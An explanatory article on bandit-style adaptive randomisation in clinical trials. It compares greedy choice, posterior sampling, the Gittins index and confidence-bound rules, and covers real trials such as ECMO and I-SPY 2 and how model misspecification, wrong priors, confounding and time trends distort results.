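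*Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials* (Villar, Bowden and Wason, 2015) is an earlier study of the same kind that used success-or-failure outcomes. Smith and Villar compare its results with their own. In both studies, the Gittins index improved patients' outcomes but had much lower power than equal randomisation. It did much better for patients than the versions with a random bonus when outcomes were success-or-failure, and about as well as them when outcomes were continuous. The standard test produced fewer false positives than intended with success-or-failure outcomes and more than intended with continuous ones, so a team can't assume that error rates from one type of outcome will hold for another.

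According to Smith and Villar, nobody had used the Gittins index in a real trial as of 2017. Its choices are largely predictable, so a doctor may know which treatment comes next and can influence which patient gets it. If doctors hold back frailer patients when the newer drug is next, that drug will look better than it is. Greedy choice has the same weakness, and the simulations don't account for it.

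### More treatments and fewer patients

Smith and Villar also simulated trials that compared three new drugs with a control, the standard treatment. One drug improved the outcome by 0.545 standard deviations and the other two by 0.178. They ran this trial with 302 patients and again with only 64, as might happen with a rare disease.

| Rule | 302 patients: share on the best drug | Power | 64 patients: share on the best drug | Power |
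|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal randomisation | 25% | 0.90 | 25% | 0.30 |
| Tempered posterior sampling | 50% | 0.88 | 36% | 0.26 |
| Greedy choice | 49% | 0.11 | 46% | 0.08 |
| Gittins index | 77% | 0.23 | 54% | 0.12 |
| Upper confidence bound with a protected control | 54% | 0.96 | 38% | 0.39 |

With 302 patients, the share who got the best drug under greedy choice had a standard deviation of 49 percentage points across trials. In about half the trials nearly everyone got the best drug, and in the other half almost nobody did.

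With 64 patients, greedy choice gave the best drug to more patients on average than tempered posterior sampling did. A short trial leaves little time to benefit from exploration, and tempering keeps each drug's share of patients close to equal for much of it. For a disease so rare that almost every patient is in the trial, Smith and Villar recommend the Gittins index or the random-bonus rule, both of which outperformed greedy choice. Greedy choice's results still varied widely, with a standard deviation of 46 points.

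The rule in the last row shows that adapting to results does not always reduce power. It reserves at least a quarter of patients for the control and divides the rest using an upper confidence bound method. It beat equal randomisation on both measures because the main question is whether the best drug beats the control, and the rule moves patients to those two groups from the weaker drugs. A trial with only two treatments cannot gain power in this way, because it has no third group to take patients from.

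Delayed updates reduce the benefit. When Smith and Villar updated tempered posterior sampling only after every 20 patients, the share of patients on the better treatment in the two-arm trial fell from 73% to 70%. In the 64-patient trial, the share on the best drug fell from 36% to 32%.

### Twelve newborns and one control

The best-known real trial of this kind is also the one usually cited against adapting to results. This 1985 trial tested extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, in newborns with dangerously high blood pressure in the lungs. *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (Sokolova, Sokolov and Polson, 2026) recounts that the first baby got ECMO and survived, the second got conventional treatment and died, and the next ten all got ECMO and survived.

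The trial assigned treatments by randomised play-the-winner, which is neither greedy choice nor posterior sampling. In the simplest version, an urn starts with one ball for each treatment, and a ball drawn at random decides what the next patient gets. The ball then goes back with a new one, for the same treatment if the patient did well and for the other treatment if not. The rule resembles "win–stay, lose–shift", an older rule described by Berry and proposed by the mathematician Herbert Robbins in 1952. Under Robbins's rule, the next patient gets the same treatment after a success and the other one after a failure.

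After the first two babies, the simple urn would hold three balls for ECMO and one for conventional treatment. If every baby on ECMO survived, the chance that the next ten would all get it is

3/4 × 4/5 × … × 12/13 = 3/13, or 23%

Posterior sampling would have made this outcome more likely. With flat priors, one success against one failure is the unlucky start from the lock-in example, so the third baby would get conventional treatment with probability 1/6. After n survivors on ECMO, that probability falls to 2/((n + 2)(n + 3)), and the chance that all ten babies get ECMO is 58%. Clipping with a 10% minimum would lower that chance to 32%, and greedy choice would raise it to 100%. Any rule that reacts strongly to the first few outcomes could have produced the imbalance, so the urn is not the main reason for it.

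The evidence for ECMO was strong by the usual Bayesian calculation. With flat priors, Sokolova and colleagues put the probability that ECMO is better at 90/91, or about 99%. Since only one baby had conventional treatment, the posterior for that treatment depends almost entirely on the prior. Earlier records suggested that about 20% of such babies survived. With a Beta(4,16) prior based on those records, the probability that ECMO is better is above 99%. Sokolova and colleagues conclude that the prior affects the estimated size of the benefit but not its direction.

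That answers the objection that the result was due to chance, but the groups may still not have been comparable. If the one baby on conventional treatment was unusually ill, its death is weak evidence against the treatment. If the babies in the old records were sicker than those in the trial, the 20% is too low. Randomisation normally guards against both problems by giving each treatment a similar mix of patients, but it can't do that when only one baby gets conventional treatment.

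James Ware faced the same choice in a trial of ECMO. According to *Does clinical equipoise apply to cluster randomized trials in health research?*, he accepted that a trial with concurrent controls would have given stronger evidence, but he chose an adaptive design because he was unwilling to keep randomising babies once the data strongly favoured one treatment.

Sokolova and colleagues also calculate an optimal Bayesian rule for when to stop such a trial. At each stage, the rule determines whether to continue the trial or stop and declare a result, but not which treatment each baby gets. If ECMO saved 80% of babies and conventional treatment 20%, their design would stop after a median of two babies per treatment and declare ECMO better in 83% of trials. But if both treatments saved 20%, it would still declare ECMO better in 13% of trials.

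### I-SPY 2

I-SPY 2 is a much larger programme that tests breast cancer drugs given before surgery. It sorts patients into eight subtypes by tumour biology and tests several drugs at once against a shared control. A drug "graduates" when its predicted chance of succeeding in a later confirmatory trial reaches 85% in some group of patients, and the trial drops drugs that look unpromising. Sokolova and colleagues report that nine of the 23 drugs or combinations graduated, and four of those later received marketing approval.

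The trial randomises patients using a modified version of Thompson's rule. Within each subtype, the odds shift towards drugs that look likely to beat the standard treatment, and a set share of patients still gets the standard treatment. If two drugs were certain to beat the standard treatment and the first was certain to be better than the second, Thompson's rule would give everyone the first drug, while odds based only on beating the standard treatment would favour both equally.

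Berry, who helped design I-SPY 2, says it proves that a trial can do good science and treat its participants well at the same time. The graduation figures show that a large trial can adapt to its results for years and still identify drugs that regulators later approve. But they are weak evidence for this way of randomising patients, because nobody ran a parallel I-SPY 2 with equal randomisation, and the rules for graduating and dropping drugs could alone have produced much of the benefit.

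### The dispute over power and imbalance

Statisticians have argued for years about whether adapting the odds is worth the trouble. One objection is the "stickiness" described earlier. In *Adaptive randomization methods for sequential multiple assignment randomized trials*, Norwood, Davidian and Laber (2024) credit Peter Thall and colleagues with raising this problem. Smith and Villar's figures suggest that it is rare under a tempered rule with two treatments and a fairly large difference between them. It should happen more often without tempering or when the difference is smaller.

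According to *The Bayesian Design of Adaptive Clinical Trials*, Edward Korn and Boris Freidlin argue that, for yes/no outcomes, adaptive randomisation may offer no substantial advantage over a fixed ratio unless the new treatment's response rate is substantially higher. The paper adds that Berry disproved their conclusion and that Lee, Chen and Yin give a balanced view based on extensive simulations.

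An example shows why the two sides can look at similar numbers and disagree. Suppose 40% of patients respond to the better drug and 20% to the other. A trial that splits 100 patients equally would have 70 non-responders on average. An adaptive trial that gives the better drug to 70% of patients needs about 110 patients for the same precision, with 77 on the better drug and 33 on the other, and would have about 73 non-responders. The adaptive trial has fewer patients on the worse drug, 33 instead of 50, but more non-responders in total.

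It has more non-responders only because it treats ten more people. With the equal design, those ten people would be treated after the trial, and six of them would not respond if given the better drug, or eight if given the worse one. Including them gives the equal design 76 to 78 non-responders among the same 110 people, compared with 73. Counting everyone seems the better comparison when all of these people need treatment. The gain is still only three to five patients in this example, and it shrinks as the difference between the drugs gets smaller.

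Stopping a trial early can reduce the number of patients needed with little change in power. Sokolova and colleagues simulated trials of two treatments whose success rates differ by 25 percentage points. A fixed trial used 100 patients per treatment. Two designs that check the results at intervals and stop when the answer is clear needed 48 and 65 on average, with almost the same power, between 0.93 and 0.96. An optimal Bayesian stopping rule that penalized each additional patient needed 14 per treatment, but its power was 0.18. Adding a reward for reaching a firm conclusion raised its power to 0.70 with 24 patients per treatment, but also raised the false positive rate to between 12% and 14%.

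CALGB 49907 tested whether the drug capecitabine could replace standard chemotherapy in women aged 65 or over with early breast cancer. The plan allowed up to 1,800 patients, with a rule for stopping early based on the predicted chance of a conclusive result. At the first check, after 600 patients had enrolled, women on capecitabine had nearly twice the rate of recurrence, and the investigators closed enrolment at 633. A further year of follow-up confirmed that standard chemotherapy was better. Stopping early spared up to 1,167 women from joining the trial after the result was already clear.

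The case for adapting the odds is stronger when there are many options. Norwood and colleagues developed versions of Thompson sampling for trials in which patients are randomised more than once. These versions start with a burn-in and allow both tempering and clipping. The researchers tested them in simulations based on real trials, including one of training in coping with cancer pain. Patients in that trial start with either one session or five, and their next treatment depends on whether their pain has fallen by at least 30%, which makes eight possible treatment plans. In the simulations, Thompson sampling could improve participants' outcomes without making later comparisons of the plans less precise.

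The ethical and statistical arguments over adaptive randomisation both continue. Sim (2019), in *Outcome-adaptive randomization in clinical trials*, calls it only a partial response to the ethical problem, because some patients still get the treatment that looks worse. *Adaptive versus fixed designs in confirmatory clinical trials* (Baas, Pin and colleagues, August 2026) has many co-authors, including Kimmelman, London and Villar, who have written on different sides of the question.

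### Replaying an old trial

These rules can also be tested on the records of a finished trial. In *A Contextual-Bandit-Based Approach for Informed Decision-Making in Clinical Trials*, Varatharajah and Berry (2022) used the International Stroke Trial, which gave 19,435 patients aspirin, heparin, both or neither. (This is Brent Berry, not the Berry of I-SPY 2.) They counted discharge alive within two weeks as a success. Their system learned separately about patients with and without atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can change the response to heparin.

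One study compared random assignment with Thompson sampling and an upper confidence bound method. The contextual approach did 72.63% better than random assignment at giving patients the most suitable treatment, and a version that ignored atrial fibrillation did 64.34% better. The study calls greedy choice a valid option but dismisses it without testing it, because it doesn't explore.

These percentages are a poor guide to how many patients would have survived. If the four treatments' success rates differed by at most one percentage point, giving every patient the best one would produce less than one extra success per 100 patients. The records also don't show what would have happened to a patient on a different treatment, so Varatharajah and Berry generated outcomes for the replay from success rates estimated from the data. In this simulation, the model that allowed for atrial fibrillation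 was correct by construction, but real patients differ in many more ways than their heart rhythm.

### Digital health

Posterior sampling is much easier to use in health apps, because a badly timed message only briefly distracts someone and the next decision is only hours away. *Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health* (Spruijt-Metz, Marlin and colleagues, 2022) describes HeartSteps II, a year-long study of a phone app that encourages walking. The study enrolled 95 inactive, overweight but otherwise healthy adults.

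Five times a day, the system decides at random whether to suggest a short walk. Every night, a Bayesian Thompson sampler analyses how many steps each participant took in the 30 minutes after each decision and adjusts the probabilities for the next day. For example, the system becomes more likely to suggest a walk at home in the morning if the person tends to walk after those suggestions, and less likely to suggest one at work in the afternoon if they ignore them. This allows up to 1,825 decisions per person over a year, but the system skips moments when the person has just been active, has recently had another message or is offline.

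Because outcomes are so many and so quick, the system can explore, and it has reason to keep exploring because people change. Some participants are expected to tire of the messages, and under the protocol the system is meant to give them a break when they do. A greedy system that stopped sending suggestions in some situation would not learn whether the person had become receptive again. Švihrová, Dei Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Designing digital health interventions with causal inference and multi-armed bandits*, note that standard bandit methods assume stable responses, an assumption that typically fails in programmes meant to change behaviour.

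HeartSteps II can't show whether posterior sampling works better than greedy choice, because everyone in it gets walking suggestions from the same Thompson sampler. The system randomises whether to send each suggestion and records the probability it used, so researchers can estimate whether sending one makes people walk more than sending nothing. To find out whether the learning helps, they would need another group whose suggestions followed a greedy rule or fixed probabilities. The published protocol describes hypotheses and methods but reports no results.

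The app's second version raised a different problem, because its users differed from the simulated users on whom the developers had tested candidate algorithms before launch. *Digital Twins for Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions (JITAIs)* (Gazi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes how the developers built the simulated users from the data of a first, six-week study. The participants in that study lived in Michigan, while the second version's users lived in Seattle, had high blood pressure and wore a different activity tracker. The new algorithm also used a measure of engagement with the app that the first study hadn't collected. The developers had to fill these gaps with assumptions, so their choice of algorithm depended partly on those assumptions.

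The second version aimed to increase steps in the half hour after each suggestion. Gazi and colleagues cite evidence that long-term activity depends more on how people feel about exercise than on short bursts of it. They are therefore changing the third version's target to people's attitudes towards physical activity, and pairing the suggestions with something pleasant. Even if the second version's sampler had learned perfectly which messages produced more steps, it might still have done little for anyone's long-term health. The same is true of a greedy system with the same target.

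## What happens to each rule when the model is wrong?

Model errors affect both greedy choice and posterior sampling, but the two rules are sensitive to different errors. The model can be wrong about the posterior's centre, which is the best estimate of how the treatments compare, or its spread, which is the uncertainty around that estimate. Greedy choice uses only the centre to choose the next patient's treatment, while posterior sampling also uses the spread.

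### Errors in the centre and in the spread

Suppose the posterior for A's advantage over B is normal, with mean 0.10 and standard deviation 0.10. On the best estimate, A cures ten more patients in 100 than B. Posterior sampling picks B whenever the drawn advantage is negative, which happens 16% of the time. That falls to 2% if the standard deviation is halved and rises to 31% if it is doubled. Greedy choice picks A in all three cases.

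The table shows how many recoveries each rule loses per 100 patients who arrive before any new outcomes are known. The third column gives the loss if the centre is right, and the last gives the loss if B is actually better by 0.10.

| Rule | Patients given B | Lost if A is better by 0.10 | Lost if B is better by 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy choice | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Posterior sampling, standard deviation 0.05 | 2 | 0.2 | 9.8 |
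| Posterior sampling, standard deviation 0.10 | 16 | 1.6 | 8.4 |
| Posterior sampling, standard deviation 0.20 | 31 | 3.1 | 6.9 |

Both rules do worse when the posterior is centred on the wrong value. Posterior sampling loses a little less because it still gives some patients B, but most of that benefit disappears if the posterior is also overconfident. At a standard deviation of 0.05, posterior sampling is nearly greedy and gives B to too few patients to correct the mistake quickly. If the posterior is centred correctly but too wide, posterior sampling gives more patients the worse treatment.

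A wrong spread doesn't change the next greedy choice, but it can change later ones, because a narrow posterior moves less when new evidence arrives. Suppose a trial elsewhere finds that B cures 15 more patients in 100 than A, with a standard error of 10 points. If the system's posterior has a standard deviation of 0.10, the two sources get equal weight, A's estimated advantage falls from +0.10 to −0.025, and greedy choice switches to B. If the standard deviation is 0.05, the trial gets only a fifth of the weight, so A's estimated advantage falls only to +0.05 and everyone continues to get A.

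For rare harms, the two kinds of error are hard to separate. Treatment D had no deaths in 20 patients, and its posterior mean death rate of 4.5% came almost entirely from the width of the posterior. A narrower posterior would also have had a lower mean, which could have changed the greedy choice.

### A harm that the model leaves out

The centre can also be wrong because the model doesn't include something that matters. In the earlier example, A has had 100 patients and B only two, and posterior sampling gives B to 36% of patients. Suppose B damages the liver and kills 5% of the patients who take it, but only months later, after the system has recorded whether they recovered from the original disease.

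Posterior sampling then adds about 1.8 deaths per 100 patients (0.36 × 5), and greedy choice adds none. Greedy choice avoids the deaths by luck, because it selected A for its recovery rate, without information about the liver damage. If A causes the liver damage instead, greedy choice adds 5 deaths per 100 patients and posterior sampling adds 3.2. If both treatments were equally likely to be the harmful one, each rule would add 2.5 deaths per 100 patients on average.

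In practice, a hidden harm is more likely to be in the newer treatment. If A killed 5% of patients, its first 100 patients would have included at least one death more than 99% of the time, and a doctor might have noticed even if the system didn't. If B killed 5%, its two patients would still both survive about 90% of the time. This favours greedy choice here only because the established treatment also looks better. Drug E, which cured its first two patients, is just as new as B, and greedy choice gives it to everyone.

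More data can make the problem worse. Suppose B really cures 70% of patients and A cures 60%. Posterior sampling gradually learns this and moves nearly everyone to B, so deaths rise from 1.8 to almost 5 per 100 patients. If a death scores −10, B's true expected utility is 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20, compared with 0.60 for A, so each patient on B loses 0.40 in expected utility. The system's records would still show a rising recovery rate. Greedy choice would almost certainly stay with A, which protects patients in this case.

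### Three long-run patterns

When the model is wrong, posterior sampling doesn't always settle on one treatment. Dai, Chen and Qian (2026), in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, classify its long-run behavior without assuming that any of its candidate models is true. They write about firms and policymakers, but the same mathematics applies to treatments.

The simplest version has two treatments, A and B, and two candidate models, each of which predicts an average score for each treatment. Individual scores vary around the true average with a standard deviation of 1. If both models recommend the same treatment, every patient gets it, and if that treatment is the worse one, regret grows linearly. In the more interesting case, one model recommends A (the pro-A model) and the other recommends B (the pro-B model).

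Each outcome changes the odds between the two models. The evidence drift of a treatment is the average change in the logarithm of the odds, in favour of the pro-A model, from one patient on that treatment:

drift = ½ × [(true average − pro-B prediction)² − (true average − pro-A prediction)²]

A treatment's drift is positive if the pro-A model predicts that treatment's average score more accurately, and negative if the pro-B model does. The long-run pattern depends on the signs of the two drifts. Throughout the table, the true averages are 0.5 for A and 0.7 for B, so each patient given A scores 0.2 lower on average than they would on B.

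| Pro-A model (A, B) | Pro-B model (A, B) | Drift from A | Drift from B | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.2 | 0.1, 0.7 | +0.080 | −0.125 | Self-confirming |
| 0.6, 0.5 | 0.2, 1.0 | +0.040 | +0.025 | Uniform dominance |
| 0.9, 0.7 | 0.5, 1.0 | −0.080 | +0.045 | Self-defeating |

In the self-confirming case, each model is exactly right about the treatment it recommends and too pessimistic about the other. Patients on A score 0.5 on average, as the pro-A model predicts, so the probability of that model rises and more patients get A. If the system gives only A, it takes about 60 patients on average to go from even odds to 99% certainty in the pro-A model. The same happens with B and the pro-B model. Dai and colleagues prove that posterior sampling eventually settles on one of the two models, and that which one depends on chance.

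The probability of each result depends on the starting odds. Starting from even odds, a calculation that treats the many small changes as continuous gives about a 39% chance of ending on A. Regret is then linear, and each later patient loses 0.2. In the other 61% of runs, nearly everyone eventually gets B and the average loss goes to zero. (An appendix to the paper also gives a short formula for this probability, but that formula ignores the starting odds and so conflicts with the main theorem.)

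In the uniform-dominance case, one model fits better whichever treatment the patients get, so the posterior always converges to it. This does no lasting harm if that model ranks the treatments correctly. In the table's example, the pro-A model is more accurate. It is off by 0.1 for A and 0.2 for B, while the pro-B model is off by 0.3 for both. But the pro-A model ranks the treatments in the wrong order, so the system eventually gives nearly everyone A. A hospital that chose between these models by how well they predict outcomes would make the same mistake.

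In the self-defeating case, each model overestimates how well the treatment it recommends will work. As the pro-A model gains probability, more patients get A and score 0.5 instead of the 0.9 it predicts, which moves the odds back towards the pro-B model. More patients then get B and score 0.7 instead of 1.0, which moves the odds towards the pro-A model again. The posterior keeps fluctuating however many patients the system treats, and Dai and colleagues show that it does so according to a fixed probability distribution that covers every value between 0 and 1.

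The two drifts have to cancel out over time, which determines how many patients get each treatment:

share on A × 0.080 = share on B × 0.045

This gives 36% on A and 64% on B (the 36% in the hidden-harm example is unrelated). The average loss is 0.36 × 0.2 = 0.072 per patient, so regret again grows linearly. This is lower than the 0.2 per patient of a system stuck on A, but every run incurs it. A continuous approximation also suggests that the posterior puts more than 90% on one of the two models about a quarter of the time, although both are wrong. A hospital that checked the posterior then could easily think the question was settled.

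### Why a correct model prevents this

In the self-confirming example, posterior sampling gets locked in even though the chance of trying the other treatment never reaches zero. Liu and Li (2015), in *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*, prove a property that rules this out when one of the candidate models is true. The quantity 1 divided by the posterior probability of the true model has an expected value after the next patient equal to its present value, whichever treatment that patient gets.

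Suppose the true model starts with a probability of 50%, so the reciprocal of its probability starts at 2. For the probability to fall to 1%, the reciprocal has to reach 100. A quantity that is never negative and keeps an average of 2 has at most a 2% chance of reaching 100. The true model's probability can therefore fall for a while, but it almost never goes to zero, so posterior sampling keeps returning to the treatment that model recommends.

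If no candidate is true, none of them has this protection. In the self-confirming example, each patient on B provides evidence against the pro-A model, and this evidence is stronger on average than the evidence each patient on A provides for it. That doesn't help if early results happened to favour the pro-A model and few patients now receive B.

### What other decision rules do

According to Dai and colleagues, the signs of the drifts depend on the true averages and the candidate models, not on how the system picks treatments. Under any rule that always gives both treatments some chance, the posterior is pulled towards certainty in the self-confirming case and away from it in the self-defeating case. Changing the rule changes how likely each result is and how the posterior fluctuates. Dai and colleagues discuss greedy choice, epsilon-greedy and a rule that draws several models and follows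 the majority, which becomes more like an all-or-nothing choice as the number of draws grows.

With even odds in the self-confirming case, the expected score is 0.30 for A and 0.45 for B, so greedy choice starts with B. By a rough calculation, it ends up stuck on A about a quarter of the time, compared with 39% for posterior sampling. Greedy choice does better here because its first choice happens to be the better treatment, and a hospital couldn't count on that.

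Epsilon-greedy with ε = 10% gives B to at least 5% of patients, but in this example that isn't enough to prevent lock-in. When most patients get A, the average drift is 0.95 × 0.080 − 0.05 × 0.125 = 0.07, so the probability of the pro-A model still rises. The results on B contradict that model, but the results on A outweigh them. To reverse the drift, the system would have to give B to more than 39% of patients at all times, which it could do by tossing a fair coin for each patient.

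In the self-defeating case, greedy choice gives A only when the pro-A model's probability is above 71%. Results on A then push that probability below 71%, and results on B push it back up. These drifts must cancel out, so in the long run 36% of patients get A and the average loss is 0.072, both the same as under posterior sampling. Epsilon-greedy with ε = 10% gives the same shares. None of these rules can avoid this loss while the system keeps the same two models.

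Dai and colleagues illustrate the patterns with a firm that chooses between a high and a low price while learning about demand. If the firm overestimates how strongly customers react to price, it cannot oscillate and eventually settles on one price. If it underestimates the reaction, sales at each price can support choosing the other, and the firm may switch between them indefinitely.

With more than two candidate models, posterior sampling usually eliminates some of them. Dai and colleagues calculate that if the drifts are random and equally likely to be positive or negative, the chance that they can balance across all m candidates is 1 in 2^(m−1), or 1 in 512 for ten candidates. The system may still oscillate forever among a few remaining models or settle on one, and there is no general reason why a remaining model should recommend the best treatment.

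In an earlier working paper, also titled *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, Dai (2025) simulated a case closer to choosing a dose. The system assumed that the average result followed a smooth curve with a single peak. In one simulation, the true curve was the same except for a sudden drop in a narrow band around the peak, where the model would look for the best choice. The best-fitting parameter values didn't settle on a single answer, and the average regret levelled off above zero. Dai nevertheless calls the average regret relatively robust compared with the correctly specified case. Linear regret can be small for each patient, so a hospital needs to estimate its size as well as know that it's linear.

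### A wrong prior

A poor prior can cause similar trouble even if the true model is among the candidates. Liu and Li study posterior sampling with two treatments and two models, one of which is true and has prior probability p. Worst-case regret over T patients grows in proportion to √(T/p) when p is small and to √((1 − p)T) when p is close to 1. They prove upper and lower bounds that match up to constants, but the upper bounds assume that no single outcome can change the odds between the models too much.

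Cutting p from 50% to 1% therefore raises the worst-case regret about sevenfold, while raising p from 90% to 99% lowers it by a factor of about three. An informative prior helps a lot if it is right, but being equally confident in a wrong one greatly increases regret.

In the hard problem Liu and Li use for a poor prior, B cures 50% of patients under both models, so results on B give no evidence about which model is true. With p = 1% and 10,000 patients, A cures 53.5% in truth and 46.5% under the other model. Greedy choice never gives anyone A and loses about 350 recoveries. Posterior sampling starts by giving A to one patient in 100, so perhaps 100 of the 10,000 patients provide useful evidence. That is too few to reliably tell the two cure rates apart, let alone to overcome odds of 99 to 1 against the true model, so posterior sampling loses nearly as many recoveries as greedy choice. Liu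 and Li conclude that posterior sampling may in general explore too little.

They also find this sensitivity in a well-known non-Bayesian algorithm that uses the prior as its starting weights. Its worst-case dependence on p is the same as posterior sampling's, apart from logarithmic factors.

Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, look at priors that are only slightly wrong. They suppose that nature draws the true effects from one prior while the system uses another. The distance ε between the two priors is the largest difference in the probabilities they give to any statement about the effects. If the treatments' average scores differ by at most B points, the wrong prior changes the total expected score over H patients by at most

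2 × H² × ε × B

The proof shows that the wrong prior changes any one patient's treatment with a probability of at most 2ε on average. Over H patients, the chance that it ever changes a treatment is therefore at most 2Hε. Once the treatments start to differ, the loss could be up to B points on each of the H patients, which accounts for the second H. Simchowitz and colleagues also use many more treatments than patients to construct priors for which the loss does grow with H².

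This guarantee is useful only for short series. If ε is 1% and a recovery scores 1, the loss over ten patients is at most two recoveries. For 50 patients the bound is 50 recoveries, which rules nothing out. Reasonable priors also differ by far more than 1%. The flat prior and the Beta(6,4) prior used earlier are about 0.42 apart for a single treatment, so the bound is useless even for two patients.

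The bound does differ between the two rules, because it grows in proportion to the number of posterior draws a rule uses. As a rule averages more and more draws, it approaches greedy choice and the guarantee disappears. This reflects a real weakness of greedy choice, since a tiny change in the prior can completely change which action it picks.

Suppose A is known to cure 50% of patients, while B cures either 90% or 10%. If the prior probability that B cures 90% is 0.51, B's expected cure rate is 50.8%, so greedy choice tries B and usually keeps using it if its cure rate is 90%. If the prior probability is 0.49, B's expected cure rate is 49.2%, and nobody ever gets it. If 0.51 is the right prior, using 0.49 means that about 180 fewer patients per thousand recover on average. Under posterior sampling, the same error only lowers the first patient's chance of getting B from 51% to 49%, and B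 still gets tried early. For the first patient, the error matters little under either rule, because the two treatments have almost the same expected cure rate.

The prior's assumptions about how the treatments' effects are related can matter as much as its average for each treatment. Simchowitz and colleagues simulated problems with six options in two groups of three, with similar effects within each group and only ten decisions per problem. One version of posterior sampling estimated the whole prior, including these similarities, from 5,000 earlier problems and did about as well as a version that had the true prior. Another version learned only the average effect of each option and levelled off at a much lower score, because ten decisions are too few to learn the similarities from scratch.

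### Underestimating the noise

Models can also be wrong about how much individual outcomes vary. Fan and Glynn study an optimised upper confidence bound method that assumes normally distributed outcomes with a known variance. If the best treatment's outcomes vary more than the method assumes, its expected regret can grow as T^r, where T is the number of patients, instead of logarithmically. As the true variance increases, r gets closer to 1, which would mean linear growth. With r = 0.75, going from a thousand patients to a million would multiply the regret by about 180, whereas logarithmic growth would double it.

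The same can happen if the method treats successive outcomes as independent when they are related. For example, an outbreak in a hospital might affect many patients in the same weeks, and a run of bad results would then be weaker evidence than it seems.

According to Fan and Glynn, large regret most likely begins when the best treatment has poor early results by chance, as in the earlier lock-in examples. More variable outcomes make this more likely, and a method that underestimates the variation gives those results too much weight.

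The result about a wrong variance covers the upper confidence bound method, not posterior sampling, but a simple calculation suggests that posterior sampling has a similar weakness. If the true standard deviation of B's outcomes is twice what the model assumes, the posterior for B is half as wide as it should be. The estimate for B is then more than two posterior standard deviations from the truth about 32% of the time, instead of about 5%.

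The error also makes recovery from a bad start much slower. Suppose A's effect is well known and B's estimate has fallen below it by two standard deviations of the correct posterior. With that posterior, posterior sampling gives B to about one patient in 44. If the posterior is half as wide, the same gap is four standard deviations, and B goes to about one patient in 32,000. Few hospitals would see that many patients with the disease, so in practice posterior sampling would keep choosing A, just as greedy choice would.

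## How do clinical data and approximate methods distort the posterior?

The way hospitals collect and process data can distort a posterior, and so can approximations in the calculation. Errors in the data often shift the posterior's centre, and more data of the same kind then narrows the posterior around a wrong value. Approximations mostly make the posterior too narrow, which affects posterior sampling more directly than greedy choice.

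### Confounding in patient records

Confounding occurs when something that influences which treatment patients get also influences how well they do. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 records of a disease, and its doctors gave a drug, F, mainly to the sickest patients. These numbers are invented:

| Patients | Recovered on F | Recovered on standard care |
|---|---|---|
| Mild illness | 90 of 100 (90%) | 320 of 400 (80%) |
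| Severe illness | 200 of 400 (50%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| All | 290 of 500 (58%) | 360 of 500 (72%) |

F raises the recovery rate by 10 percentage points in both groups. It looks 14 points worse in the bottom row because 80% of the patients who took it were severely ill. If the records don't include severity, the model can learn only from the bottom row.

With flat priors and 100 records in these proportions, the posterior probability that F is better is about 7%, so posterior sampling would still give F to about 7 patients in 100. With all 1,000 records, the probability falls to about one in 700,000, and posterior sampling gives F to almost nobody, just like greedy choice. The posterior narrows because the 14-point gap between the two groups of patients is real, although the drug didn't cause it.

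Recording severity would solve the problem, since F has the higher recovery rate in both upper rows. New outcomes can also help if the system's recommendations now determine who gets F, rather than doctors' impressions of severity. Suppose half of the new patients are severely ill, so the true recovery rates are 70% on F and 60% on standard care. Greedy choice gives everyone standard care, and the estimated rate for standard care falls from 72% towards 60%. That is still above the 58% estimated for F, so the system will almost certainly never recommend F again.

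Posterior sampling does return to F, but slowly. After 1,000 new patients on standard care, it gives F to just under 1% of patients. Posterior sampling and greedy choice each lose nearly 100 recoveries over those 1,000 patients. Ignoring the records and tossing a coin for each patient would lose about 50.

### Changes over time

In a trial that adapts to its results, a general improvement can look like a difference between treatments. Suppose A and B are equally good, and recovery on both rises from 30% among the first 50 patients to 54% among the next 50, perhaps because surgeons are gaining experience. The trial splits the first 50 equally. A happens to be slightly ahead, so 40 of the next 50 patients get A. Even without counting A's early lead, its expected recovery rate over the whole trial is 45%, compared with 37% for B, because a larger share of A's patients were treated late.

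A larger trial with the same pattern of allocation would show the same gap with a narrower posterior. Comparing only patients treated in the same period removes the gap. If recovery rates fall over time, the favoured treatment instead looks worse than it is, which makes the system more likely to switch. Rising recovery rates are more dangerous for greedy choice, because the estimate for an abandoned treatment stays at the level of the early period, when fewer patients recovered.

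Villar, Bowden and Wason (2017), in *Response‐adaptive designs for binary responses*, measured how often such trends make a trial declare a difference that doesn't exist. They simulated 5,000 trials for each scenario. In one set of scenarios, 100 patients arrived in blocks of 10 or 20, and the success rate on every treatment started at 30% and rose by up to 24 percentage points. The statistical test was designed to declare a false difference in 5% of trials.

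Equal randomisation kept false positives to 5% whatever the trend. Tempered posterior sampling produced somewhat too many even without a trend, and substantially too many once the rise reached 8 points. The trend had almost no effect on a different adaptive rule, designed to preserve power, so the problem depends on how strongly a rule shifts patients towards the leading treatment. The study didn't include greedy choice, which shifts them most strongly.

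Trends can also come from changes in who enrols. BATTLE, a lung cancer trial that recruited from 2006 to 2009, enrolled more smokers later on. Villar and colleagues simulated a similar drift in trials with three treatments, in which the share of patients with a favourable biomarker rose from 50% to 95%. A randomised version of the Gittins index produced false positives in about 17% of these trials. Including the biomarker in the analysis reduced this to about 6%, but this adjustment is possible only if the biomarker was measured.

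Another correction works even when nobody knows what is changing. It repeatedly replays the trial's allocation rule on the observed outcomes to estimate the differences the rule would produce between equally good treatments. This restored the 5% error rate but greatly reduced power. In trials of 150 patients where one treatment was 40 points better, the Gittins version had 81% power with the usual test and 61% with the corrected one. Equal randomisation had 99%.

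### Missing outcomes

Outcomes missing purely by chance do less harm. The posterior is then wider than it would have been with complete data, but it still accurately summarizes what was recorded, and more patients make up for the loss.

Greedy choice can still be sensitive to which outcomes are missing. Chen and colleagues simulated trials of 200 patients with two treatments that both succeed 90% of the time. When half the outcomes on one treatment were missing and none on the other, greedy choice gave about 63% of patients the treatment with complete records. Tempered posterior sampling split patients almost evenly. An upper confidence bound method gave only about 34% of patients the treatment with complete records, because it adds a bonus for treatments with less data.

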